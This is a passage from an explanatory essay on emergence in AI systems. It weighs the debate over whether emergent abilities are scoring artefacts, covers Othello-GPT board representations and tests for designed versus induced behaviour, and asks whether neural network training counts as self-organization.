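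Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers. More than 92 per cent of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent there appeared under just two scoring methods. One requires the output to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the correct option highest. The multiple-choice method can create a jump too. On a question with two options, a model scores 0 whether it gives the correct one a probability of 0.2 or 0.45, but it scores 1 at 0.55. When they scored LaMDA by the probabilities it assigned, its jumps on the multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

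They also produced jumps on purpose. They trained image-recognition networks whose accuracy rose smoothly with size, then gave credit only when a network classified every image in a short series correctly. The resulting curves looked like those published for language models.

### How much the scoring explains

If we apply the formula to three-digit sums and count each answer as three symbols, the cube root of the share of correct answers roughly estimates the chance of getting one digit right. The shares below are few-shot results from Brown and colleagues.

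| Weights | Sums correct | Estimated chance per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 20% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.9% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% |

The estimate rises by only one point when the model grows from 2.7 to 6.7 billion weights, then by 23 points when its size roughly doubles from there. The scoring helps explain why the smaller models seem unable to add at all, but by this estimate it does not explain the whole bend. The estimate is too crude to show that the bend is real, because mistakes in different digits are not independent and some answers have four digits.

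Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments do not settle this either. The researchers could query only four models, and the largest had 26 times as many weights as the next largest. If performance changes abruptly somewhere within that gap, no scoring method could reveal it. Rogers and Luccioni similarly object that the original claims rest on too few model sizes to call any rise sharp, and they expect that intermediate models would make the curve smooth. They may be right, but too few models have been tested to be sure.

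Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some published cases of emergent abilities appeared to be mirages, and they warned readers not to conclude that language models cannot have such abilities. Schaeffer went further in comments to Stanford HAI, saying there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The paper's results do not support this, because a system can change smoothly and still have properties that its parts lack. For example, the slow flow of a liquid through a pipe changes smoothly with pressure, but the liquid has bulk properties that no molecule has.

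Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models gave the correct answer increasing probability while their scores stayed close to chance. They did not think this explained why the scores rose when they did. According to Rogers and Luccioni, Wei later argued that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones people care about. For example, a bank transfer is no use if one digit of the account number is wrong. Rogers and Luccioni reply that the jump might then be a property of the score rather than of language models, since Schaeffer and colleagues produced one in a very simple network.

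Both points are reasonable, and they concern different definitions. If emergence means that a model can do something useful that smaller models cannot, an all-or-nothing score is appropriate, and addition counts as emergent. Researchers who use the word to mean an abrupt change in the model itself have to show that the jump does not come from the scoring method.

### Jumps under smooth scores

Later papers looked for abrupt changes that different scoring would not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tests models at different points in training on two large sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. It scores them by accuracy and by two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the squared error in the model's probabilities. All three began to improve only after the pre-training loss fell below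 a certain value. The abrupt change therefore remained under the Brier score, which had removed the jumps when Schaeffer and colleagues used it on LaMDA. This is consistent with their own warning that some emergent abilities may be real.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that how a score relates to mastery of the task matters more than whether the score is continuous. For example, a model that raises the probability of the correct option from 10 to 20 per cent on a four-option question has improved, but it is still below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

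Another reply uses a task that small models cannot do at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval problem with adjustable difficulty. A transformer, the type of network that most language models use, needs a minimum number of layers to solve the problem at each level of difficulty. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. The result shows that some abilities have a real threshold, but three-digit addition may not be one of them. Many practical tasks allow partial solutions instead of requiring an exact number of steps, as an artificial task can.

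*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. If the jump were a quirk of one measure, the others would be unlikely to show it at the same point. This is better evidence than a jump in a single test score, although measures of the same model may be related.

The argument continues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still introduces emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly with scale, then gives Schaeffer and colleagues' objection. In the July 2026 version of his review, McKenzie compares the situation with physics, where a new state of matter usually comes with an order parameter, a quantity that marks the transition. Finding the right one can take brilliant insight, and language-model researchers have not agreed on an equivalent.

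### Predicting when an ability will appear

Researchers can sometimes predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models that lack it. In the five-symbol example, anyone who had tracked the chance of getting each symbol right could have forecast the rise from 3 to 59 per cent. Wei and colleagues wrote that nobody can predict emergent abilities this way because smaller models lack them, but that does not follow.

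Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend smooth measures for forecasting. Researchers can extrapolate the probability of each symbol and convert the result into the score they care about. This method fails if the smooth measure's curve also bends, as the rough estimate for GPT-3 suggests it might.

The loss-based definition can also help predict when an ability will appear. Developers can predict a model's loss quite accurately from its size, data and computing power, so if they know that an ability appears below a certain loss, they can work out when to expect it. But they learn the threshold only after some model has crossed it, so this method cannot predict an ability that no model has yet shown. A theoretical result, such as the minimum number of layers a task requires, can do so, but only if someone already understands the steps of the task.

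Wei has argued that some abilities can be extrapolated from models a thousand times smaller, while others can't be extrapolated even from models half the size. Rogers and Luccioni object that the comparison is unfair. The thousandfold figure comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, whose developers knew in advance which test they wanted to predict and had worked to make it predictable. Nobody had done this for the BIG-Bench tasks.

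In May 2026, Stanford HAI reported on a method, based on ideas from educational testing and the science of measurement, that greatly reduces the computation needed to predict how the largest models will scale. Sudden new abilities are harder to predict. In 2025, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* still described them as difficult to foresee from smaller models, and Krakauer and colleagues wrote that no theory predicts which tasks need only a larger network and which need a change in its internal structure.

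### What a jump in scores leaves out

Krakauer and colleagues argue that even a real jump in scores would not be enough to show emergence. They give the example of a computer program that may fail every test until a programmer adds the last control loop, and then pass them all.

They also doubt the comparison with phase transitions. Temperature is a single number, while the "scale" of a language model refers to billions of interdependent weights, a huge body of human writing, or both. They distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, in which many simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system takes in structure from a complex environment. Quartz is an example of knowledge-out emergence. It produces a voltage under pressure because of how its atoms interact, and nobody designed or trained the atoms to do this. Brains, economies and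 language models are knowledge-in systems. They can be emergent, but their behaviour alone is weak evidence of emergence, since training may have built an ability piece by piece.

What Krakauer and colleagues look for is a new, compressed description inside the network. They list five conditions and say that emergence typically requires at least some of them:

- **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organization that a short description can capture.
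- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organization allows a new description.
- **Compression:** the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
- **Novel bases:** the system finds a new set of building blocks, an internal "alphabet", for encoding regularities.
- **Generalization:** abilities that arise from one task help with different tasks.

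The paper's list does not specify how many conditions must hold, although in its conclusion one is enough. By that standard, few-shot learning might qualify through generalization alone, even if no one has looked inside the network. But the paper also requires a coarse description that still predicts the network's behavior, so it seems best to treat generalization as supporting evidence.

Researchers have started to look for such a description of addition. Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and tested them by transplanting activity from one problem into another. In their illustration, a model is adding 347 and 231, which make 578. They replace the activity of its "units" neurons with the activity from 261 + 512, which is 773, and the model answers 573, with only the last digit changed. Researchers can therefore predict the effect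 of the intervention by treating the addition as three digit-by-digit sums, which would be hard to do from a list of weights.

However, the description is incomplete. In one model with 8 billion weights, the intervention produced exactly the intended answer in 51 per cent of cases for the units digit, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that another, smaller model had not learned a general rule for addition, although the researchers had expected it to. None of this work was on GPT-3, so it does not show whether the rise from 8 to 80 per cent came with a change inside the network.

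### The network that predicts Othello moves

The best-known candidate for a compressed internal description comes from a much smaller network. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Because a disc may change colour many times, a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

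Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues described in 2023, has about 25 million weights. It learned to predict the next move from lists of moves, without seeing a board. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the moves it predicts are reliably legal, which could be because it relies on superficial patterns in the lists or because it keeps track of the position.

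To find out, researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes could recover the true board. When the researchers then altered this activity, the network's predictions changed. The second experiment matters because a probe may find information that the network does not use.

The board is a good example of a summary variable. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and the position and the player to move determine which moves are legal. If the next move is a random choice among the legal ones, nothing else about the game so far helps predict it. The position and the player to move are then enough to identify the causal state, in Shalizi's sense.

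Krakauer and colleagues call this a possible case of emergence through compression. But they cite a study claiming that the internal model was not very compressed and amounted to a large "bag of heuristics", and they thought there was only weak evidence that the network used the board to choose its moves.

Other researchers are more confident that the network uses its board representation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a network that first updates its board and then predicts legal moves from it. *MetaOthello* (2026) likewise treats the interventions as evidence of a causal effect. Much of the work these papers cite is older than the critique by Krakauer and colleagues, so the disagreement is partly about how to weigh the same experiments. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, add that seven language models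 formed similar representations of the board, with an accuracy of up to 99 per cent. This makes it unlikely that the board is an accident of one network, but it is weaker evidence on whether the networks use it.

The "bag of heuristics" claim is harder to dismiss, but it may be compatible with the network representing the board. A network could work out the position through hundreds of small rules, each covering a few squares, and still have the position available as a summary. Emergence in this sense depends on whether the summary still predicts the network's moves when the position is unusual and some of the small rules fail. *MetaOthello* makes a demanding test of this kind possible by training networks on games with different rules, so that the same list of moves can lead to different boards.

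*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites work that found a board representation even in networks with a single layer, although the representation grew stronger as researchers added layers.

### Three cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the three cases. In it, "no explicit training" means that nobody set the ability as a goal. Rogers and Luccioni's strict version has its own row.

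| Definition | Few-shot learning in GPT-3 | Three-digit addition | Othello board |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No relevant training data | No, since text contains runs of similar items | Very unlikely, since text contains arithmetic | No, since the moves determine the board |
| Learned from pre-training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absent in small models, present in large ones | Depends on the task | Yes within the GPT-3 family | No, one layer is enough |
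| Sharp and unpredictable | Not on most tasks | Disputed | No, it strengthens with depth |
| Compressed description inside the network | Test scores cannot show it | Partly, in later models | Probably |

The definitions conflict most clearly over addition and the Othello board. Addition is a clear example of emergence for Wei and colleagues, whose definition excludes the board because even the smallest networks have it. For Krakauer and colleagues, the board is the more promising case, and GPT-3's addition scores are not evidence of emergence. The first three rows do not distinguish the cases, because the answers within each row are practically the same.

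## Is there a clear line between induced and designed behaviour?

The Stanford definition distinguishes induced behaviour from behaviour that someone constructed. The distinction is clear for an ant trail and an ordinary computer program. It is harder to apply to a trained network, because its developers choose a goal and the data but leave the weights to a training procedure. A skill the network learns can therefore count as designed in one sense of the word and not in another.

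### Drones and starlings

You can't tell whether someone designed a system's behaviour just by watching it. Vega and Nowzari compare a light show, in which about 400 drones form a picture of a bird, with a murmuration, a large flock of starlings that keeps changing shape. They find that engineers tend to call both a swarm because both coordinate successfully, while biologists and psychologists tend to exclude the drones because of how the picture comes about. Vega and Nowzari also exclude the drones, because they do not act on what they sense and someone outside controls them.

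They propose as a general rule that whatever kind of emergence produces a group behaviour, a simpler kind could produce the same observable behaviour. To see why this is plausible, suppose someone films a flock, works out each bird's path, and programs a separate drone to follow each one. The drones would copy every turn of the flock without responding to one another, and no one could tell them from the birds by their recorded positions alone.

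A disturbance would show the difference. If a falcon flew at both groups, the starlings would swerve and regroup, while the drones would stay on their paths. Vega and Nowzari make the same point about robots that look like living swarms only under controlled conditions.

But this experiment only shows whether the parts react to their surroundings. An engineer could give the drones sensors and program them to part and regroup, and they would pass the falcon test as planned. To find out whether someone designed a behaviour, we also need to know how the system came about.

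### A test based on surprise

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), proposed a test that takes the design into account. Researchers in artificial life build lifelike systems out of software, robots or chemicals. The three were concerned that their colleagues labelled anything unexpected "emergent" and then did not always look for the cause. They took their inspiration from Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Like Turing's, their test relies on human judgement instead of a formal definition. It has three conditions:

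- **Design:** a designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language, L1.
- **Observation:** an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole in a different language, L2.
- **Surprise:** the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

The surprise has to last, because it is easy to surprise people for a moment. The test is how hard it is for the observer to work out how the interactions in L1 lead to the behaviour in L2.

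Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells, is one system that passes. It moves forward one cell at a time. If it lands on a black cell, it paints it white and turns left, and if it lands on a white cell, it paints it black and turns right. These rules are all of L1. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant builds a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends in one direction forever. "Highway" is a word in L2, and someone who knows the rules will still be surprised to see one.

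A wall-following robot fails the test. Its two simple behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, together make it travel alongside a wall. Luc Steels, another artificial-life researcher, had called this emergent because the robot neither senses nor uses the category of being at an equal distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues disagreed, because anyone who knows the two behaviours can easily deduce the result. So a system can meet De Wolf and Holvoet's condition that no part represents the whole and still fail this test.

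Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* (2000), applied the test to neural networks that classify inputs, such as handwriting recognizers. L1 consists of the rule for each neuron, the layout of the network and its weights. L2 describes which inputs the network assigns to which class. Someone who knew every weight would still be surprised that the network can classify new handwriting, and could not fully explain why it can. Ronald and Sipper therefore called such networks emergent.

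They illustrated the gap between the languages with an invented story. An engineer trains a network to recognize the faces of known troublemakers at the entrance to a city hall. It recognizes 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory, but only 2.3 per cent on its first day at work. The engineer discovers that the lighting at city hall is different, which is an explanation in L2. But the engineer does not know how to explain the failure in terms of neurons and weights, and can only train the network again on site.

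The first condition of the test fits a network less well than it fits Langton's ant. Someone wrote the ant's rule in full, but Ronald and Sipper's language of design for a network includes the weights, which no designer chose. To "know the design" of a network therefore requires only a list of its weights, not an understanding of what each one is for.

### What happens as understanding grows

The result of the test can change even though the system stays the same. In 1987 Craig Reynolds published a simulation of flocking in which each bird follows three rules: avoid crowding nearby birds, match their average heading, and steer towards their average position. The simulated flock parts in front of an obstacle and reunites behind it. Ronald and colleagues wrote that this was a clear case of emergence at first but might no longer pass, because the technique had become so common in computer graphics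 that it was no longer surprising. Ronald and Sipper likewise expected that engineers who use neural networks would understand the process better over time, perhaps years, and that its emergence would fade.

Vega and Nowzari quote Carlos Gershenson's remark that emergence would in that case be "a measure of our ignorance". They agree that a system's classification should not change just because people learn more, and they recommend stating whose knowledge the classification is relative to. That makes the label usable, but it would have to specify a group and a date, such as "emergent to graphics programmers in 1987".

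The flocking example also doesn't distinguish between two ways in which surprise can fade. An animator who has run the simulation a thousand times expects a flock, but may be no better at deriving one from the three rules. If the test depends on the difficulty of connecting L1 with L2, familiarity alone should not change the result. A later version of the test, in Ronald and Sipper's *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001), comes closer to separating the two by adding that the observer of a network cannot "predict without exact computation" how it will classify new inputs. This condition resembles Bedau's weak emergence, and it would remain true however used to neural networks people became, unless someone found a shortcut.

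A behaviour does not become designed because people have grown used to it or can explain it. Even after programmers understood flocking, no animator had drawn the flock's route around an obstacle. People can also be surprised by a result they aimed at. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise", as when an engineer expects a network to work and is still amazed that it does. Surprise can therefore suggest, but not prove, that nobody planned a behaviour in detail.

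### Training towards a target

In the face scanner story, Ronald and Sipper point out that the goals of training belong entirely to L2. The engineer specifies which faces to recognize, but not what any neuron should do, and training finds weights that produce the result. Langton's ant is built in the opposite order, since its designer writes the local rule first and then finds out what it produces.

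The same is true of evolved robots, which Ronald and Sipper added in 2001. A computer generates many controllers, scores each by how well the robot behaves, and keeps and varies the best. The scoring rule, called a fitness function, usually describes the behaviour of the whole robot. Ronald and Sipper still classified these robots as emergent.

This has an odd consequence for wall-following, one of the behaviours Ronald and Sipper list for evolved robots. If the fitness function rewards following walls, the behaviour passes the test even though it is exactly what someone asked for. Steels's robot fails the test, although nothing in it represents the behaviour. Ronald and Sipper make this less odd by saying that the surprise centres on the learning process and only "in many cases" extends to the resulting behaviour. Even so, passing the test is clearly not the same as being undesigned.

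Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They classify supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples labelled with the right answers, as top-down design and "not emergence". They say the same of controllers trained by reward. But they put large language models in a separate category, "scale-triggered" emergence, even though developers also train these to improve a score. They leave the dispute about emergent abilities open.

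A better reason for treating the cases differently is how closely the training target resembles the behaviour. The target "recognize these faces" almost describes what the face scanner does, while "predict the next word" doesn't describe translating French.

Krakauer and colleagues approach the problem by distinguishing two kinds of emergence, knowledge-out and knowledge-in, according to where a system's structure comes from. In a knowledge-out system such as quartz, the structure comes "for free" from interactions between simple parts. In a knowledge-in system, learning or evolution adjusts each part individually, so much more of the structure may have come from outside. If extensive training has "programmed" a behaviour, they write, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent".

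One possibility they raise is that language works as a kind of programming language, so that training on enough text installs skills much as a programmer would. The more information about the world text contains, the weaker the case for emergence. In the extreme case, the model would have an internal detail for every external one, and would not need or form a summary.

That seems right for the extreme case, but most skills may be less extreme. For example, there are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a network could learn to multiply them by storing every answer or by forming a procedure that works on the digits. Training would have "programmed" the skill either way, but only the procedure gives a shorter description that still predicts what the network will do.

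Krakauer and colleagues accept that behaviour can be both shaped and emergent. Their examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocks and insect trails, where evolution has shaped the rules each animal follows. Heavy training therefore does not rule out emergence, though it is a good reason to examine a network's internal workings before calling a skill emergent.

### Four tests of "not designed"

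Much of the confusion comes from asking a single question where there are at least four. A behaviour can be

- **absent from the objective:** the score that drives training does not reward it;
- **absent from the data:** the training material contains nothing from which the system could have learned it;
- **unknown to the developers:** they did not know that the system would acquire it, or from what; or
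- **not traceable in the weights:** nobody can explain how the trained system produces it.

Translation by Google's PaLM is a good test of the distinction between induced and designed behaviour because researchers have searched the model's training data. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) note that such models translate surprisingly well, although nobody deliberately gives them the translation examples used to train ordinary translation systems. They found that PaLM's training text nevertheless contained more than 30 million translation pairs, in at least 44 languages.

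In small-scale experiments, Briakou and colleagues also found that this accidental bilingual text substantially affected a model's ability to translate, though the effect shrank as the models grew. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that the amount of bilingual text significantly affects how well a model translates, even when researchers add no translations themselves. When they added translations only at the start of training, the ability disappeared completely after the supply ran out, which is strong evidence that the data sustains the skill. Because the effect shrinks in larger models, it is unclear how much bilingual text they need.

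It is less clear whether translation was absent from PaLM's objective. Nobody chose it as a goal, but the loss rewarded it wherever the training data contained translation pairs, because predicting the second sentence of a pair well amounts to translating the first. When a model learns by predicting its data, the first two tests are not independent, because whatever the data contains becomes part of the objective.

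The answer to the third test changed over time. Nobody could have said how much bilingual text PaLM had trained on until the researchers developed a method for finding the translation pairs.

On the fourth test, their study traces the skill to the data, not to the weights. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) shows what linking the two might involve in much smaller networks. It describes training transformers on data generated by simple algorithms. Particular kinds of data improved particular reasoning skills. Combining one kind of layer from one network with another kind from a second network also gave a better starting point for learning several skills. This suggests that what each network had gained was at least partly located in separable components.

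The answers are different for a skill trained by reward. In an invented example from 2001, Ronald and Sipper describe an engineer who evolves a robot to clear rubbish from office floors at night. It picks up 72 per cent of the items it finds, but follows strange paths that the engineer can explain only with partial descriptions and educated guesses. The objective includes picking up rubbish but not the paths, because the score depends only on how much rubbish the robot collects. The robot had no examples to copy, so both the skill and the paths came from trials and scores.

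| Test | PaLM's translation | The robot's rubbish collection | The robot's paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the objective | As a stated goal, yes; in effect, no | No | Yes |
| Absent from the data | No | Yes, since there were no examples | Yes |
| Unknown to the developers | Its source was, until they searched the data | No | Yes, until they watched the robot |
| Not traceable in the weights or controller | Open | Mostly | Mostly |

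Nobody had made translation a goal, although the skill was in the data. Rubbish collection was the goal, but there was no data to learn it from. Calling both skills "not designed" therefore means making two different claims. The robot's paths meet all four tests reasonably well, even though the engineer explicitly ordered the behaviour they are part of. Much the same could happen when developers reward a language model for correct final answers without specifying the steps that lead to them.

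The tests also differ in how stable their results are. The contents of the objective and the data are fixed once training ends, although people may take a long time to discover them. What developers know, and what they can trace in the weights, changes as research advances. Keeping the tests separate means these last two answers can change without changing the answer about what the system was trained on and for.

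### Does every ability come from the data?

In 2024, Rogers and Luccioni said they knew of no model ability without a basis in the training data, and they cited several findings that point to such a basis. One suggests that few-shot learning arises only in transformers trained on sequences similar in structure to those used to test it.

Test questions can be misleading even when they are new. A 2023 study used newly written questions, checked them against public web data, and concluded that GPT-4 had a very advanced "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe and want. At least two later studies concluded the opposite.

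*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) provides a method for relating a model's answers to its data, which is part of what Rogers and Luccioni found lacking. The researchers took two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and identified which documents in 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of their training data had most influenced the models' answers. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question, and the answer itself often appeared in the most influential ones. For three simple kinds of mathematical problem, the same documents tended to influence the answers to different questions of the same kind. These documents often contained a method, such as a formula or code that showed how to get a solution.

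This supports Rogers and Luccioni in one respect, since even reasoning has a basis in the data. But a method is a different kind of basis from an answer. A document that explains how to find the slope of a line makes it possible to find slopes that no document mentions. "Absent from the data" can therefore mean that the data lacks the answer, the method, or even the simpler skills behind the method.

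If any relevant method or component counts as a basis, the claim that every ability has a basis is probably true. But it is also very hard to refute, because it is difficult even to name a skill for which a large part of the internet contains no relevant method, example or component. A claim this broad also implies little about which answers a model can produce.

### What the proofs of 2026 add

Open problems are useful here because nobody could have put the answer in the training data. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a precise limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed, now called the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it together with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming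 language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed the proof. In September OpenAI had also released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

The Riemann proof shows that a model can help produce a result that its training data did not contain. Rogers and Luccioni warned that a "new" test question may closely resemble an old one, but that does not explain a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years.

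Mathematical writing is full of proofs, and many people had worked on this problem, so Claude's training data may well have included the kinds of ideas and techniques used in the proof, even though it did not include a successful way of combining them. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because Alpöge provided part of the direction, the proof is not a clean test of what the model could do alone.

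In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but had found something new about the zeros of the zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis. The company called this an "unintended byproduct" of the original request and said it extended mathematicians' existing ideas. The November proof, by contrast, was what Alpöge was looking for. Training could not have rewarded either result specifically, because nobody knew them yet, but it could have rewarded skill at mathematics in general.

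Many people did not anticipate the proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. But a wrong forecast is weak evidence about whether the behaviour was designed, because people can also misjudge how soon an engineering project will succeed.

None of this refutes Rogers and Luccioni's claim, because the ability to prove theorems has an obvious basis in text. But the proof shows that the claim implies few limits on what models can achieve. Researchers could test how much a model depends on particular ideas by training one without the papers that contain them and giving it the same problem. This would extend the small-scale experiments on bilingual text to research mathematics, but it would cost far more.

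Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version of the proof for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called unreadable. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". As with the history of the R pentomino, a computer can follow every step of the proof, but nobody yet has a shorter way to reach the result.

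Mathematicians may well find a short proof. McBurnett also quotes Terence Tao, who wants his colleagues to spend more effort on digesting proofs, so that a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". A short proof would explain why the hypothesis is true, but not how a network with Claude's particular weights came to make the crucial suggestion. This is the gap between L1 and L2 that Ronald and colleagues had in mind.

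## Are neural networks and groups of AI agents self-organizing?

Steinhardt wrote that emergence is most common in self-organizing systems, and gave biology and economics as examples, with machine learning added in brackets. He did not say whether he meant a network during training, a finished model, or a group of interacting models, and these do not all meet the criteria for self-organization equally well.

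### A network in training

De Wolf and Holvoet call a system self-organizing only if its order increases without external control and it adapts to keep its structure. Order seems to increase as a neural network trains. *Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models* (2024) measures this change by how varied the interactions between neurons are and how regular the overall structure is, and treats it as self-organization. But an increase in order alone does not show that a network organized itself, because books also become more ordered when a librarian sorts them.

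The absence of external control is the hardest criterion to apply to neural network training. De Wolf and Holvoet allow a self-organizing system to receive data from outside, but not instructions. Training text is data, since it contains nothing about weights. The loss is not an instruction either, since it does not indicate what to change. The update, however, specifies how far to move every weight, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion changes at each step. If the program that calculates these changes is outside the system, it controls the system in extreme detail.

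Unlike the librarian, the training program has no plan of the finished arrangement. It only works out which small changes would lower the loss on the current text. Training therefore involves very detailed control but no plan, which may be why some people see it as engineering and others as self-organization.

The answer depends on where we draw the boundary.

| What counts as the system | What comes from outside during training | Free of external control? |
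|---|---|---|
| The weights | A change to every weight at every step | No |
| The weights, the loss and the training program | Text | Yes, if text is ordinary data |
| All of these and the training data | Nothing | Yes |

Some researchers draw the boundary as widely as in the last row. *Self-organized criticality in neural networks* (2021) defines a neural network as a set of seven components, including the loss function and the probability distribution of the training data. Such a network contains both its goal and its surroundings, so hardly anything outside it could control it. The definition is legitimate, but it makes the criterion too easy to meet, as counting the librarian did for the books.

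The middle boundary seems the most useful because it includes the machinery that engineers start and then leave to run. It also makes the question partly empirical. If engineers stop a run halfway to change the step size or fix a problem, they are controlling it from outside. A run without such interventions is more self-organizing than one with many.

Ashby would probably have accepted a neural network as self-organizing only in combination with its training program, because he held that a machine can improve its way of behaving only with the help of a second machine. The training program resembles the upper level of his homeostat, except that it calculates how to change the connections instead of trying new ones at random.

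Adaptability is easier to judge, because the weights keep adjusting to the data as long as training continues. If someone set a few weights to zero, further training would usually repair much of the damage. But the network keeps only the structure that its current data supports. In the experiments on bilingual text, it lost the ability to translate after the translations in its training data ran out.

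### After training ends

A trained model with fixed weights does not meet the order or adaptability criteria for self-organization. Its weights do not become more organized with use, and the model does not repair them if a storage error damages some. Even if we count the company that restores the file from a backup as part of the system, the company does the organizing.

Each word a model produces becomes part of the text it reads next, and in few-shot learning its behaviour improves over the course of a prompt without any change to its weights. But the user's prompt usually tells the model what to do, which is an outside instruction. An agent that runs for weeks and keeps its own notes would be a better candidate for self-organization, because it would have written much of the text that steers it.

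GPT-3 can therefore do arithmetic without being a self-organizing system, although the training that produced it was arguably self-organizing. This fits Steinhardt's remark that self-organizing systems tend to produce emergent behaviour, if by "machine learning" he means training.

### Learning without a teacher

Researchers on neural networks also use "self-organization" in a narrower sense, which *Testing Self-Organizing Multiagent Systems* (2019) traces to Shun'ichi Amari. In this sense, a neuron self-organizes if it changes its weights using only its own state and input, "without a teacher or error signal". *Democratic Reinforcement* (1996) similarly argues that animals can learn without an external intelligence to teach them, while artificial networks still needed one and so took shape "by design rather than by self-organization".

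The best-known network that learns without a teacher is the self-organizing map, which the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982. It consists of units in a row or a grid, and each unit has as many weights as an input has numbers. When an input arrives, the computer finds the unit whose weights are closest to it. This unit, the winner, moves towards the input, and its neighbours move a little too:

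new weights = old weights + step size × *h* × (input − old weights)

where *h* is 1 for the winner and falls towards 0 with distance from it along the row or grid.

Suppose four units in a row have the weights 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the step size is 0.5, and *h* is 0.5 for direct neighbours and 0 beyond them. If the input is 0.1, the second unit wins and moves to 0.15. The first moves from 0.9 to 0.7, the third moves from 0.6 to 0.475, and the fourth stays at 0.4. Because each winner's neighbours move towards the same input, units next to each other come to respond to similar inputs. Nobody sorts the units, but after many inputs a jumbled row usually ends up in order, either from low to high or from high to low, depending on chance.

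Even here, engineers have some control, because they normally reduce the step size and the range of *h* on a schedule they choose. Once the step size reaches zero, the map is as fixed as any finished model. Finding the winner also requires comparing all the units, which goes slightly beyond Amari's description. Still, no part of the procedure contains a correct answer or a score.

| Method | What comes from outside | What drives the change in the weights |
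|---|---|---|
| Kohonen's map | Inputs | The distance between the input and the weights |
| Next-word prediction | Text | An error, with the text's own next word as the answer |
| Labelled answers | Inputs and a correct answer for each | An error, with the label as the answer |
| Reward | A score for what the system did | The score |

By Amari's definition, only Kohonen's map is self-organizing. Training a network to predict the next word doesn't require people to label the answers, but it does use an error signal. Each neuron's weights change according to the error at the network's output, which cannot be determined from the neuron's own state and input.

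The goal comes most clearly from outside when a system is trained by reward. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) call the agency of artificial systems trained this way "derived rather than intrinsic", because someone else specifies their objectives and rewards. But a goal can leave much about how a system reaches it unspecified. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reward to train three simulated agents to push a box around obstacles together, then measured how strongly each agent's actions depended on the states of the other two.

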